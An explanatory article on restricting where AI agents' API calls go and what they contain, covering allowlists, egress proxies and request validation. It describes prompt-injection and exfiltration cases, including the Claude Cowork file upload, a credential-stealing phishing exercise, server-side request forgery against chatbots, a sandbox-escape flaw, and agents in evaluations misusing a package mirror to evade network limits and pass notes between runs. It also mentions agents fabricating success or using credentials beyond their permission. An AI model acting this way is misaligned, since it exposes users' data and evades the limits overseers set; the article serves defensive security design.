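# Restricting where an AI agent's API calls go and what they may contain

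## What an API call contains and who can check it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or calls to other programs, with little step-by-step supervision. Much of what it does beyond its own machine is done through API calls. An API (application programming interface) is the set of operations that a service offers to other software, and an API call is a request, sent over a network, for one of those operations. People who deploy agents often limit these calls by mediation, which means placing a checkpoint between the agent and the service to allow, change or refuse each call before it takes effect.

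Such a checkpoint can apply two kinds of rule. Destination control allows or refuses a call based on the host, address or port it goes to. Request validation compares the call's method, path, headers and body with a fixed description of permitted requests. An operator's choice between them depends on how much of the call the checkpoint can read.

The example throughout is a coding agent that a company has asked to fix a bug in its online shop's software. The agent needs three hosts. It sends its working context to a model API, where the language model runs, and receives the next step in return. It reads and writes the company's code on a code-hosting site, and it downloads the libraries that the code depends on from a package registry. Blocking any of these hosts would stop the work, so an operator has to leave all three open.

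### One HTTPS call, part by part

Suppose the agent has fixed the bug and now has to submit the change for review through a call to the code-hosting site. Its software uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to look up the IP address for a hostname, say `api.codehost.example`. It then opens a connection to that address on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS.

The client next begins the handshake of TLS, the encryption layer that turns HTTP into HTTPS. One IP address often serves many sites, so the client's opening message, the ClientHello, normally names the host it wants in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), which lets the server pick the right certificate. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, call this field perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted. The remedy they specify became an internet standard in March 2026, according to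 the RFC Editor's *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026). The client encrypts its real ClientHello under a public key that the hosting provider has published, and wraps it in an outer message with innocuous values. An observer on the network then learns which provider the client is contacting, but not which of the provider's sites. Rescorla and colleagues note that plain DNS queries and IP addresses can still reveal the site, though encrypted DNS and shared addresses are closing those gaps. A defender who only watches passing traffic therefore cannot rely on learning the hostname.

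Once the handshake is over, the client sends the HTTP request itself, inside the encryption. For the coding agent it might look like this:

```
POST /repos/acme/shop/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.codehost.example
Authorization: Bearer 9f2c71e0
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Length: 60

{"title":"Fix rounding","head":"fix-rounding","base":"main"}
```

Kansas State University's *Request Format* sets out the fixed layout of an HTTP request: a request line, headers, a blank line, and an optional body. (Newer versions of HTTP pack the same parts into binary frames.) The request line opens with the method, here `POST`, followed by the path, which identifies the list of proposed changes in the repository `acme/shop`. The method indicates the purpose of the request, according to an older edition of the HTTP standard quoted in a reference list on GitHub. That edition classes some methods as "safe",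 meaning essentially read-only, including `GET`, which fetches a page or a file. A client using a safe method asks for no change on the server, but a `GET` request can still carry private data outward in its path.

The headers give the service what it needs to process the request. Copes's *Anatomy of a request* covers the common ones, which specify the intended host, the body's encoding, and its length in bytes. The `Authorization` header holds the credential. Its first word names the authentication scheme. Under the `Bearer` scheme, anyone who holds the string that follows can act with the permissions attached to it. Other headers can leak information in smaller ways. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, warns in the current HTTP standard (June 2022) that the `Referer` header may reveal a user's browsing history or the name of an internal resource. It suggests that intermediaries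 worried about this make narrow edits, such as replacing internal domain names with pseudonyms.

The last part of the call is the body, which here is a few fields in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The `head` field specifies the branch that holds the agent's changes, and `base` specifies the branch that should receive them. Changing `base` from `main` to `production` directs the proposed change to a different branch, but the host, method, path and credential stay the same.

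An HTTP client about to send a large body may send the request line and headers first and wait for a go-ahead. Under the IETF standard, a server or proxy that can determine the outcome from the method, target and headers may respond before any of the body arrives, with an error if necessary. To check a rule about the value of `base`, it needs the body.

### What each checkpoint can read

A plain firewall filters traffic by address and port. With a domain-filtering proxy, the agent's software requests a connection to a named host. If the host is on the allowlist (the operator's list of what is permitted, with everything else refused by default), the proxy connects and passes the encrypted bytes along. Because the request names the host, the proxy does not need to read the SNI field. A decrypting proxy acts as the endpoint of the agent's encrypted connection, reads the request, and re-encrypts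 it before sending it to the service.

| Part of the call | Firewall | Domain-filtering proxy | Decrypting proxy | The service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP address and port | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hostname | only if the lookup or handshake exposes it | yes | yes | yes |
| Method and path | no | no | yes | yes |
| Headers, with the credential | no | no | yes | yes |
| JSON body | no | no | yes | yes |
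| Account behind the credential | no | no | only if the operator supplies it | yes |

Two widely used products filter traffic by domain by default. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, its sandbox's built-in proxy checks the requested hostname and does not terminate or inspect TLS. Operators can customise the proxy with their own rules for outgoing traffic. Docker, whose sandboxes run agents in small virtual machines, says its network filter restricts which domains a process can reach but not what the traffic contains. For the call above, such a proxy could record the time and size of a connection to `api.codehost.example` on port 443. The record would be very similar for a call that deleted the repository.

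The service that receives a call can read all of it, but only a checkpoint on the company's side can apply the company's own rules to it. The code-hosting site verifies that the credential is valid and that the account behind it may propose changes to `acme/shop`. It has no record of what the company asked this agent to do today, so if the credential also permits deleting branches, the site will delete one on request. The company's checkpoint also has a limit, shown in the last row of the table. A proxy that decrypts a request can read the credential, but the credential is just a string of characters, so the proxy cannot distinguish the company's account from someone else's unless the operator has configured it with the string to expect.

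### Where bad calls come from

An agent can send a harmful request for quite different reasons, and the defences that suit one may do nothing about another.

In a prompt injection, text that the agent reads leads it to follow an attacker's instructions. The coding agent could encounter such text in a bug report, a code comment or a package description. InfoQ (2026) reports that a malicious file led Anthropic's Claude to upload a user's files to an attacker's account.

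A model can also overreach with no attacker involved. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) says that sufficiently capable agents under pressure may fabricate success, suppress evidence of failure or act covertly to avoid abandoning a task. A coding agent that lacks permission to publish its fix might use a stronger credential it finds on the machine.

Hostile code is the third source, and the model may receive no sign that anything went wrong. Coding agents routinely run installation scripts, test suites and tools that other people wrote. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool called `validate_patch` that checked patches, as advertised, but also silently deleted a system file holding password data. The tool call and its output both looked normal, so defences that read only the agent's transcript had no evidence of the deletion. Two of them let the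 call through. Another avoided the deletion only because it had refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never reached the malicious one. A system that monitored events on the machine flagged the deletion, but killed the process only after the file was gone.

The same study suggests that an agent's own caution helps little. Joos and Pradel combined ordinary bug-fixing tasks with 340 attacks, delivered through injected prompts, malicious tools, scripts already on the machine, and tests in a poisoned repository. Against an unsupervised agent, 99.41% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers built these attacks for the study, so the figure does not estimate how often agents meet such attacks in ordinary use. Some of the attacks also require no misjudgement by the model, because running the tests in a poisoned repository is enough to trigger them.

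Mediation does not need to identify what caused an attempted call. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic argues that credentials which never enter the agent's sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the attempt is caused by an attacker, the user or the model's own inventiveness. A rule on outgoing requests also works regardless of the cause, provided it acts before the call goes out and covers calls made by every program the agent starts as well as those the model explicitly requests.

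### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Both provisos are much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, defence had mostly meant a barrier around the machine and its users. Anderson (1972) explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that a barrier was no longer enough, because the new threat was a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run his own programs. An agent with a valid credential and a shell is in much the same position.

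The study's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of authorised kinds of use. Anderson pictured the list as a matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a running program, each column for an object, such as a file, and the entry where they meet gives the kinds of access allowed, for instance reading or writing. The mechanism had to meet three requirements:

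- nobody can tamper with it;
- the system always invokes it;
- it is small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

The study used them to criticise Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check for most of the time that the operating system was working on the program's behalf, so the system did not always invoke it. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would not have helped, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big to analyse completely.

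Anderson's matrix makes the difference between the two controls fairly precise if the agent is a row and the outside services are columns. Under destination control, each entry is either blank or "connect". Request validation fills the entries with kinds of access, such as permission to read a repository and propose changes to it but not delete anything. Anderson's 1972 design already had entries this specific, so a plain list of hosts is less detailed than that design, though simpler to run.

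In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder made the second requirement a general principle, which they called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They also distrusted any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. Their principle of fail-safe defaults is the reasoning behind the allowlist. If a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, a user complains and someone fixes it, but a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed for years.

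In recent work on agents, Steinder and Franke argue that the platform must intercept and authorise every action an agent takes, because the platform can enforce good behaviour and a prompt can't. Yet they also argue that nobody can declare permissions in advance for an agent that discovers and chooses its APIs as it reasons about a task. Joos and Pradel similarly criticise fixed rules, which in their example missed the malicious tool and blocked seven harmless calls. This objection looks hard to answer for an agent that browses the web freely. But the coding agent has three known hosts and a modest number of operations on each, so someone could write most of its list of permissions in an afternoon.

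### Three meanings of "semantic"

Writers on agent security often call the finer control "semantic", a confusing term because they use it for at least three different things.

In proposals for gateways between agents, "semantic" refers to matching goals with capabilities. *Gateway Mediation Layer for AI Agent Collaboration* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes a gateway that receives a statement of a user's or agent's goal. The gateway compares the statement with descriptions of available agents and tools, takes policy and evidence of trust into account, and selects, rejects or constrains a candidate. An earlier version had "semantic layer" in its name, but Yang and colleagues dropped the term to emphasize the gateway's interfaces and outputs rather than its internal matching of meanings. The gateway helps decide which service should get a task before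 any concrete request exists.

"Semantic" can also refer to content judgement, in which a model judges what a request is for. In Joos and Pradel's checkpoint, a language model rates how necessary and how safe each action is for the current task. Content judgement adapts to tasks that nobody foresaw, but it cannot meet Anderson's third requirement because no one can test a language model's answers exhaustively.

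For request validation, the relevant sense of "semantic" is fixed rules about what a request means and how it is built. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, includes a "Semantic Boundary Gateway" that accepts only structured messages and checks every field against a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a message may have and the values each may take. The gateway expressly does not try to infer an agent's true intent. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also uses fixed rules, but to keep records rather than to block requests. Its "semantic normalization" translates each tool's operations into a few action types, such as read, write or share, and a few classes of resource, such as document or repository, without using a model or looking at the content. It would translate the coding agent's `POST` to `/repos/acme/shop/pulls`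 into something like a write to a repository.

Fixed rules of this kind can check only data that someone has described. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) presents a proxy for enforcing policy on agents' tool calls, and acknowledges that the proxy can govern only what a connector, the component that links it to a service, exposes as typed data. Tools often lack such descriptions, at least for their output. The paper cites a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 234 of the tools, about one in eight, declared a schema for their output.

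## Controlling destinations: how it works and what it stops

If a script in the online shop's test suite tries to send a file to a host other than the three the coding agent needs, destination control should block the connection. Blocking it reliably takes several steps, because each step leaves a gap that the next has to close.

### From the sandbox to the approved host

The operator first removes the ordinary network connection. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, shell commands in Claude Code's sandbox have no direct route out. On Linux, each command runs in its own network namespace, a private copy of the machine's networking with no link to the outside. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks every connection except the one to the sandbox's proxy. A rule inside the agent's own HTTP code would be weaker because, as Imam (2026) points out in *Control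 where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, it only helps when a call uses that code, and a test script has no reason to.

The one remaining exit leads to an egress proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through. Anthropic runs this proxy outside the sandbox, where confined code cannot easily tamper with it. Claude Code gives programs the proxy's address through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. Some programs, including most database drivers, ignore these variables and so cannot connect at all, even to an allowed host. This is inconvenient for developers, but it means that the block works even on programs that ignore the proxy settings.

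The proxy then compares the requested hostname with the allowlist and refuses anything that isn't on it. Operators list hostnames because IP addresses change too often. Microsoft notes that GitHub and the big package registries use large IP ranges that change frequently, so a stale list of addresses breaks the agent. The way an entry is written also affects what it allows. In Claude Code, an entry without a port allows every port on the host. In Docker's sandboxes, `*.codehost.example` covers the subdomains but not `codehost.example` itself. Imam suggests starting with exact hostnames, which a reviewer can understand without working out what a wildcard covers.

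A sandbox that blocks requests by default must also block them when the list of allowed domains is empty. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, the open-source package on which Claude Code's sandbox is built did not properly enforce network restrictions in that case. Code could therefore have made outside requests even when an operator had left the list empty to block everything. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

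Next, something has to turn the approved name into an IP address. If programs inside the sandbox do this themselves, they need to reach a name server, which is one more destination. For example, the documentation of E2B, a company that provides sandboxes for agents, says that once an operator allows any domain by name, E2B also opens the sandbox to Google's public name server at 8.8.8.8. This allows all traffic to that address, not only name lookups. Adding the address to the deny list does not block it, so the operator has to change a separate setting for name servers. It's simpler for the proxy to do the lookup, as Claude Code's does once a hostname has passed the allowlist.

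The answer to the lookup also needs a check. Whoever controls a domain decides which address it points to, so an approved name can lead back into the operator's own systems. Claude Code's proxy refuses a connection if the name resolves only to local addresses. Anthropic counts three kinds:

- loopback addresses such as 127.0.0.1, which a machine uses to talk to itself;
- link-local addresses, including 169.254.169.254, where cloud machines look up information about themselves and often obtain credentials;
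- any other address assigned to the user's machine.

Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. It now checks the address first, but still permits private ranges such as 10.0.0.0/8, which companies use for their intranets. The check does not run when an upstream corporate proxy does the lookup. Any proxy that makes such a check should connect to the address it checked, since a second lookup may return a different one.

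Finally, the proxy can compare the approved hostname with the one in the SNI field and drop the connection if they differ. For HTTPS traffic, E2B's filter checks the SNI hostname against the list and then connects to that domain itself, regardless of which public address the program inside the sandbox supplied. By default, Claude Code's built-in proxy checks only the requested hostname.

### What happens to an unlisted host

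Products differ in how they handle a program's request for an unlisted host. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and its allowlist starts empty. In ordinary interactive use, Claude Code prompts the user to decide whether to allow a new host. In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts each command needs, and a separate classifier model reviews the list together with the command. Approval opens those hosts for that command only. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the proxy lets unlisted hosts through unless an administrator or user has locked the list. The `strictAllowlist` setting makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts in every mode. Without a lock of this kind, the allowlist only identifies hosts that need no further decision, and a program may still reach others.

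Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and hosting agents, attaches the policy to the agent's definition, outside its code. In Imam's example, an agent that checks invoices needs two hosts, one for payment records and one for vendor information. The policy allows both by exact name and sets the default action to `Deny`. However, it starts in `Audit` mode, which observes calls, and blocks them only in `Enforced` mode, so a reviewer who sees only `Deny` could think the agent is more confined than it is. Foundry allows its own platform connections separately, and these continue even when the default is `Deny`. When Imam wrote in September 2026, the feature was a preview that Microsoft did not intend for production use. Foundry's managed virtual networks can also restrict outbound traffic. According to Microsoft, in their "Allow only approved outbound" mode, Azure Firewall enforces optional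 hostname rules on ports 80 and 443.

Docker's *Policies* explains that the user chooses a starting policy. "Open" allows everything, while "Locked Down" blocks even the model API. "Balanced" would allow the usual services behind the coding agent's three hosts without further setup, but it also allows container registries and common cloud services that the bug fix may not need. Microsoft's *Control egress* describes a separate sandbox product in Azure, where refusal by default depends on a second setting, traffic inspection. Deny rules work only when inspection is set to `Full`, and traffic bypasses the policy altogether when it is set to `None`.

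The same pair of rules can have opposite effects in different products:

| Product | Before the operator adds rules | If an allow rule and a deny rule both match | Traffic other than HTTP and HTTPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | sandbox off; once on, an empty allowlist | deny wins | TCP only, through the proxy |
| Docker | the user picks one of three policies | deny wins | TCP if a rule names the address and port; never UDP or ICMP |
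| E2B | everything allowed | allow wins | rules by IP address only |
| Azure sandboxes | the operator chooses allow or deny as the default | the first matching rule wins | blocked under `Full` inspection, except Azure's DNS |

An operator moving from Docker to E2B could carry over a list of exceptions and find that they no longer block anything. Imam recommends testing one permitted call and one that the policy should refuse. E2B's firewall has to accept a connection before it can decide whether to allow the destination, so a blocked connection can look open from inside the sandbox. Only a real reply from the service shows that traffic got through.

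### When the instruction comes from the user

Destination control is most valuable when the model has no reason to suspect harm. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude Code with a harmful prompt. The prompt came in an email from a supposed collaborator and read like routine instructions, but it also asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

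Defences in the model work largely by comparing an action with what the user wants. If a bug report tells the coding agent to upload credentials, the instruction conflicts with the user's request to fix a bug, and the model or a classifier may notice. Anthropic reports that in a benchmark of such prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5 to 6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The February exercise involved no such conflict because the instruction was in the user's own message. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

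The proxy refuses the upload if the outside server is not on the allowlist, regardless of what caused the attempt. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment hold in this situation, namely controlling outgoing traffic and keeping the credential file out of the agent's reach. The 25 runs measured the model's compliance, not the strength of these limits, so the conclusion rests on how the limits work. The reasoning seems sound to the extent that the limits are independent of the user.

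Claude Code's default settings do not quite meet that condition. Its sandbox lets commands read most of the machine, including the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their credentials, so the network rule may be the only barrier left. In ordinary interactive use, an unlisted host brings up a prompt for the user, who has just been persuaded that the task is legitimate. An operator defending against this attack would want the strict allowlist and a rule that blocks reading the credential file, and would also need separate rules for any tools that run outside the sandbox.

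Relying on prompts has a more general problem, which is that users pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows. Anthropic found this with Claude Code, whose users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic then added a sandbox that denies network access by default and limits writing to the workspace, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. This is good evidence that a sandbox makes an agent more convenient to use, but little evidence about security, because it measures interruptions, not attacks. A sandbox with a serious hole could produce the same figure. Users may read the remaining prompts more carefully, which would be a benefit, but the figure doesn't measure that either.

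### Requests to internal services

Blocking internal addresses protects against a different problem, server-side request forgery. A program on a company's server can often reach services that outsiders can't, such as an administration page that accepts any request from the same machine. In this attack, an outsider gets the program to send a request to one of those services for them. An agent with a tool for fetching web addresses is an obvious target.

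Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a deliberately vulnerable application with a chatbot that answered questions about concerts. The chatbot had a single tool, which fetched any address the model gave it. An administrative interface with user records listened only on the machine's loopback address, so the chatbot could reach it but the public could not reach it directly. In April 2026, the researchers tried four kinds of attack through the chat window on seven models, ten times each. At least one kind worked on five of the models. Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden request in all 40 trials, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The ten trials of each attack were not independent, because they took place in a single conversation. The results describe the models as served that month.

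The researchers then wrote an allowlist of addresses into the model's instructions and told it to refuse anything else. This stopped every attack made directly through the chat, on all seven models. They also hid an attack in a concert review that the chatbot would read while answering an innocent question. Six of the models resisted it in every trial, but Llama made the forbidden request ten times out of ten, up from six without the allowlist. The increase may not mean much with so few trials. Still, the ten failures show that a model can have the list in its instructions and go to an address that isn't on it, whereas a list at the proxy does not depend on the model's compliance.

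Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the network block loopback, private and link-local addresses, along with cloud metadata services, unless the application clearly needs them. This makes sense because the attack depends on the server reaching a place it doesn't need to reach. They also want the application to build each address from a checked event identifier, so that the model never supplies a whole address.

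Loopback traffic has to be blocked on the agent's machine because it never leaves that machine to reach a firewall at the edge of the company's network. On Linux, Claude Code gives each sandboxed command a private `localhost` (the network name for the machine itself), which contains only servers that the command has started. On macOS, the sandbox blocks direct connections to local servers by default. Developers who need such a connection can change a setting, but this opens every service on the machine's `localhost`, including any that require no login.

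### When the name and the endpoint differ

On the modern web, a hostname often doesn't identify a single endpoint, although the steps so far assume it does. When many sites share the same machines, those machines can use the encrypted `Host` header to choose which site to serve. A proxy that reads only the requested hostname and the SNI may therefore approve one site while the request reaches another. E2B warns that on shared infrastructure, such as content delivery networks and online storage, allowing one hostname can also allow other destinations behind the same endpoint. Anthropic acknowledges the same weakness in Claude Code's default proxy.

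A related problem came to light in October 2026 in Vercel Sandbox, a tool for running code in isolation. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security startup AIR found a flaw in the sandbox's network filter that could let an agent get data to an unapproved server without connecting to it directly. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out, and said Vercel needed time to find a fix. Everything looked normal from the sandbox's side, so a log of its connections would not have given the operator much warning.

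E2B's advice for stricter isolation is to use endpoints that no other customer shares, or to enforce the restrictions through a proxy of one's own. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests a custom decrypting proxy, which could compare the `Host` header with the approved name. Whoever installs one takes over the whole job, however, because Claude Code's own allowlist, prompts and check on local addresses no longer apply to the traffic sent through it. And a proxy that correctly identifies every endpoint still leaves open the misuse of a permitted service, which a policy restricting only destinations does not prevent, as Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Grades the Agent?*

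## Why an approved destination grants every function it offers

The coding agent's allowlist contains `api.codehost.example` because the agent has to submit its bug fix there. As far as the proxy is concerned, the same entry lets the agent delete a branch, invite a stranger into the repository, or write to a repository that belongs to somebody else. The argument behind this is short:

1. The task needs certain operations on a host.
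2. The host offers many other operations under the same name, usually to many customers.
3. A destination rule depends only on the host, address and port, which are the same for all of these operations.
4. Therefore a rule that allows the needed operations allows all the others.

Let d(r) be the destination of a request r. A destination rule depends only on d(r), so if d(r1) = d(r2), the rule gives both requests the same verdict. The conclusion can therefore be false only if a premise is false, for example if some host offers nothing beyond what the task needs.

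This conclusion applies to the checkpoint, but the service also has its own checks. The code-hosting site will still refuse to delete a branch if the agent's credential doesn't permit it. The entry therefore grants everything the host will do for any credential the agent can get. A proxy that forwards encrypted traffic can also count the bytes and cut off an unusually large upload. But the coding agent sends long stretches of code to the model API all day, so a limit low enough to stop a confidential file would probably stop the work too.

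### Accounts, operations and onward requests

An approved host leaves three gaps, and they need different repairs.

If an encrypted request carries an outsider's credential, an upload to an approved host puts the company's data in the outsider's account, where the outsider can collect it. Cloud customers had this problem before they used agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns on its security blog that people may use non-corporate credentials to move company data into personal AWS resources. A rule that allows Amazon's hosts without checking the account permits uploads to an employee's private storage as well as the company's.

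A call can also use the right account for the wrong operation. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent asked to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The tightest policy for this task would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and would deny it everything else in GitLab. A rule on GitLab's hostname can't limit the agent to those actions. Nor can it adjust if the user's next task is to summarise the same issue, when the agent only needs to read. In Claude Code on the web, Anthropic does check more than the hostname, sending Git commands through a proxy that validates the authentication token, the branch name and the repository.

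The third gap is that an approved service can connect to destinations that the agent cannot. Many services make requests on a customer's behalf, for instance to import a file from a web address. The agent's proxy handles only the call to the approved service, which then connects onward from its own network, where the agent's allowlist does not apply. Houlamy and colleagues made their remark about destination-only policies in reference to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations misused a package mirror that they had permission to reach, both to get around their network limits and to pass notes between runs.

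Checking the credential doesn't stop an agent from deleting a branch that the company's own account is allowed to delete. A list of permitted operations can block that deletion, but it doesn't stop the agent from uploading data under a stranger's key if uploads are permitted.

### What the proxy checked in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine with access to a folder that the user selects. An egress proxy limits where that code can connect. In January 2026, Willison (2026) relayed a finding about this proxy from the security company Prompt Armor in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. A malicious file in the user's folder had led Claude to upload other files from the folder to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. Anthropic described the case from the defender's side in May.

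Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The proxy compared the request's destination, `api.anthropic.com`, with the allowlist, as its designers had intended. The destination was on the list because Cowork cannot work without Anthropic's API. The proxy did not check the credential in the request, which was the attacker's, so the request uploaded the files to the attacker's account through the Files API, the part of Anthropic's API that stores documents.

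The request was an ordinary, well-formed upload with a working key, so whether request validation would have caught it depends on the rules. A schema that allowed uploads and required only that the key be a string would have let it through, however carefully it specified the other fields. A ban on uploads would have stopped it but left the underlying mistake in place, since the proxy would still have accepted a stranger's key for every other operation.

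Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the session token issued to that machine. Claude can still upload data if the token permits it, but only to an account that the attacker cannot open. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something themselves, which prevents one form of onward request.

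The check has to happen on the user's side because the servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The attacker's key was valid there, and only the virtual machine has the information that this session should use a different key. But running the check inside the virtual machine is a weakness under Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the mechanism. According to Anthropic, only two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms would survive an agent that gained full control inside it, and a proxy running there presumably would not survive.

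Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" that opens every function reachable through the domain. Its claim that defences in the model couldn't have helped in this case, because there was nothing anomalous to catch, seems too strong. The instruction came from a file, not from the user as in the February phishing exercise, and it conflicted with what the user wanted. Defences in the model look for that kind of conflict. They will miss some, though, and Anthropic notes that the log afterwards shows only a successful, authorised API call.

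### How much a normal allowlist admits

Cowork's allowlist failed at a single host, and the lists for coding agents are often much longer. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how security restrictions affect the performance of twelve coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. Their strictest setting allowed 205 domains, adapted from Anthropic's default list for Claude Code on the web. They print the full list, which is a good sample of what an operator might consider reasonable.

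Fifteen of the 205 entries are wildcards. Two of these, `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, cover large parts of Amazon's and Google's clouds, including storage that any customer can rent. The list also includes GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where anyone can open an account, and several monitoring services, such as Datadog and Sentry, which exist to receive data from their customers' programs. A developer could justify most of these entries, but each of these services also has many customers who have nothing to do with the operator. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` can create a path for exfiltration, and Docker warns that allowing `github.com` permits access to any content on the site, including what other users have posted.

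In the study, the benchmark's official solutions needed 30 domains, and 21 of them were not on the list. Yet the network rule alone made only one of the 89 tasks impossible, because a host on the list had an equivalent for every other file the rule blocked. For example, the list leaves out `huggingface.co`, the main site for sharing AI models, but Davidovich and colleagues obtained identical model files from an older Hugging Face store under `*.amazonaws.com`.

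All of this was legitimate work, and it involved downloading content rather than sending private files out. The study measured how much the restrictions reduced performance, not how well they protect. Still, it shows that leaving a site off the list does little to keep its content out if the list allows shared hosting.

Some operators use far shorter lists. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare that allows research and development agents to reach three hosts: `api.anthropic.com`, `api.github.com` and `api.linear.app`, the API of the project tracker Linear. This is close to what the coding agent needs. The list keeps the agents away from arbitrary email servers and web addresses, whatever their instructions, but all three hosts are shared services. The design's operations agents may reach Anthropic's API, `hooks.slack.com` and `api.telegram.org`.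 Their list limits them to two messaging services but doesn't limit who receives the messages.

### The semantic gap

Computer security has long used the term "semantic gap" for this kind of mismatch, where people state a policy in one set of terms and the mechanism that enforces it works in another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a later paper from Christodorescu's group, illustrates the gap with a web browser. An operating system can control which files the browser may write, but the browser itself has to control which cookies it sends to which site, because cookies mean nothing at the operating system's level. Conventional systems have several such layers, and a designer can place each rule at the layer where its terms apply. An agent turns a request in ordinary language straight into shell commands and API calls, with no layer in between for a rule such as "comment on this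 issue and do nothing else".

Rules about hosts and ports can't refer to a "comment" or an "issue", but rules about HTTP requests can. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that relies on this. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, but a rule about clicks would break whenever a button moved. ceLLMate instead applies its policies to the HTTP messages that result from the agent's actions, using information that the website's developers supply.

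This is a good argument for checking requests, but checking doesn't fully solve the problem. A policy such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on context, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that formal policy languages can't express it. The paper also argues against letting a language model decide, for much the same reason that content judgement fails Anderson's third requirement.

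*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the network enforce both fixed rules and rules about context. The paper argues that fixed rules on connections keep an agent from reaching unapproved services but don't stop it from sending too much information to an approved one. Rules about context are usually written in the agent's prompt, which leaves the agent to enforce them on itself. The proposed remedy is a sidecar, a separate program that runs beside each agent and intercepts its messages, tool calls and API requests. A policy server outside the agent's reach supplies the rules. The sidecar applies fixed rules to clear-cut requests and sends the others to a "semantic engine", which considers the data, the task and the user's intent. The engine can allow a request, change it, refuse it or refer it to a person. This goes well beyond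 controlling destinations, because the sidecar reads whole requests and relies partly on judging their content.

Network engineers commonly object to such designs by citing the end-to-end argument, which Saltzer, Reed and Clark published in 1984. It is often summarised as advice to keep the network simple and leave complex work to the machines at either end. Tran and colleagues reply that the argument's actual test is whether the endpoint can do the job completely and correctly. Here the endpoint is the agent, which can't reliably block its own leaks if an attacker can manipulate it. This reply seems right, and it supports any checkpoint outside the agent, whatever rules it applies.

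For the rules about context, Tran and colleagues borrow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. Under this idea, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the roles of the sender and recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. Sending a restaurant-booking service medical details that belong in a health application violates the norm. Tran and colleagues would turn such norms into a function, `check_flow(sender, recipient, task, labels)`, and run it each time data moves. The function could be as predictable as an allowlist if the data is labeled correctly.

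Labeling the output is the hard part because a language model blends everything in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that at present the only safe assumption is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. Once the coding agent had read one confidential file, everything it sent afterwards would count as confidential, including the bug fix.

Tran and colleagues support their reference design with reasoning but no experiment. Their point about oversharing with an approved endpoint fits the Cowork case well. Their claim that enforcement in the network leaves no part of the job to anyone else is harder to accept, because they acknowledge that the design can't control what an outside service does once data has left the company. That includes any onward requests the service makes.

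### Narrower hosts, private mirrors and per-customer names

An operator who would rather not decrypt traffic could look for hosts that offer little beyond what the task needs. Approving such a host would still grant every function it offers, but that would do no harm because so few of them fall outside the task.

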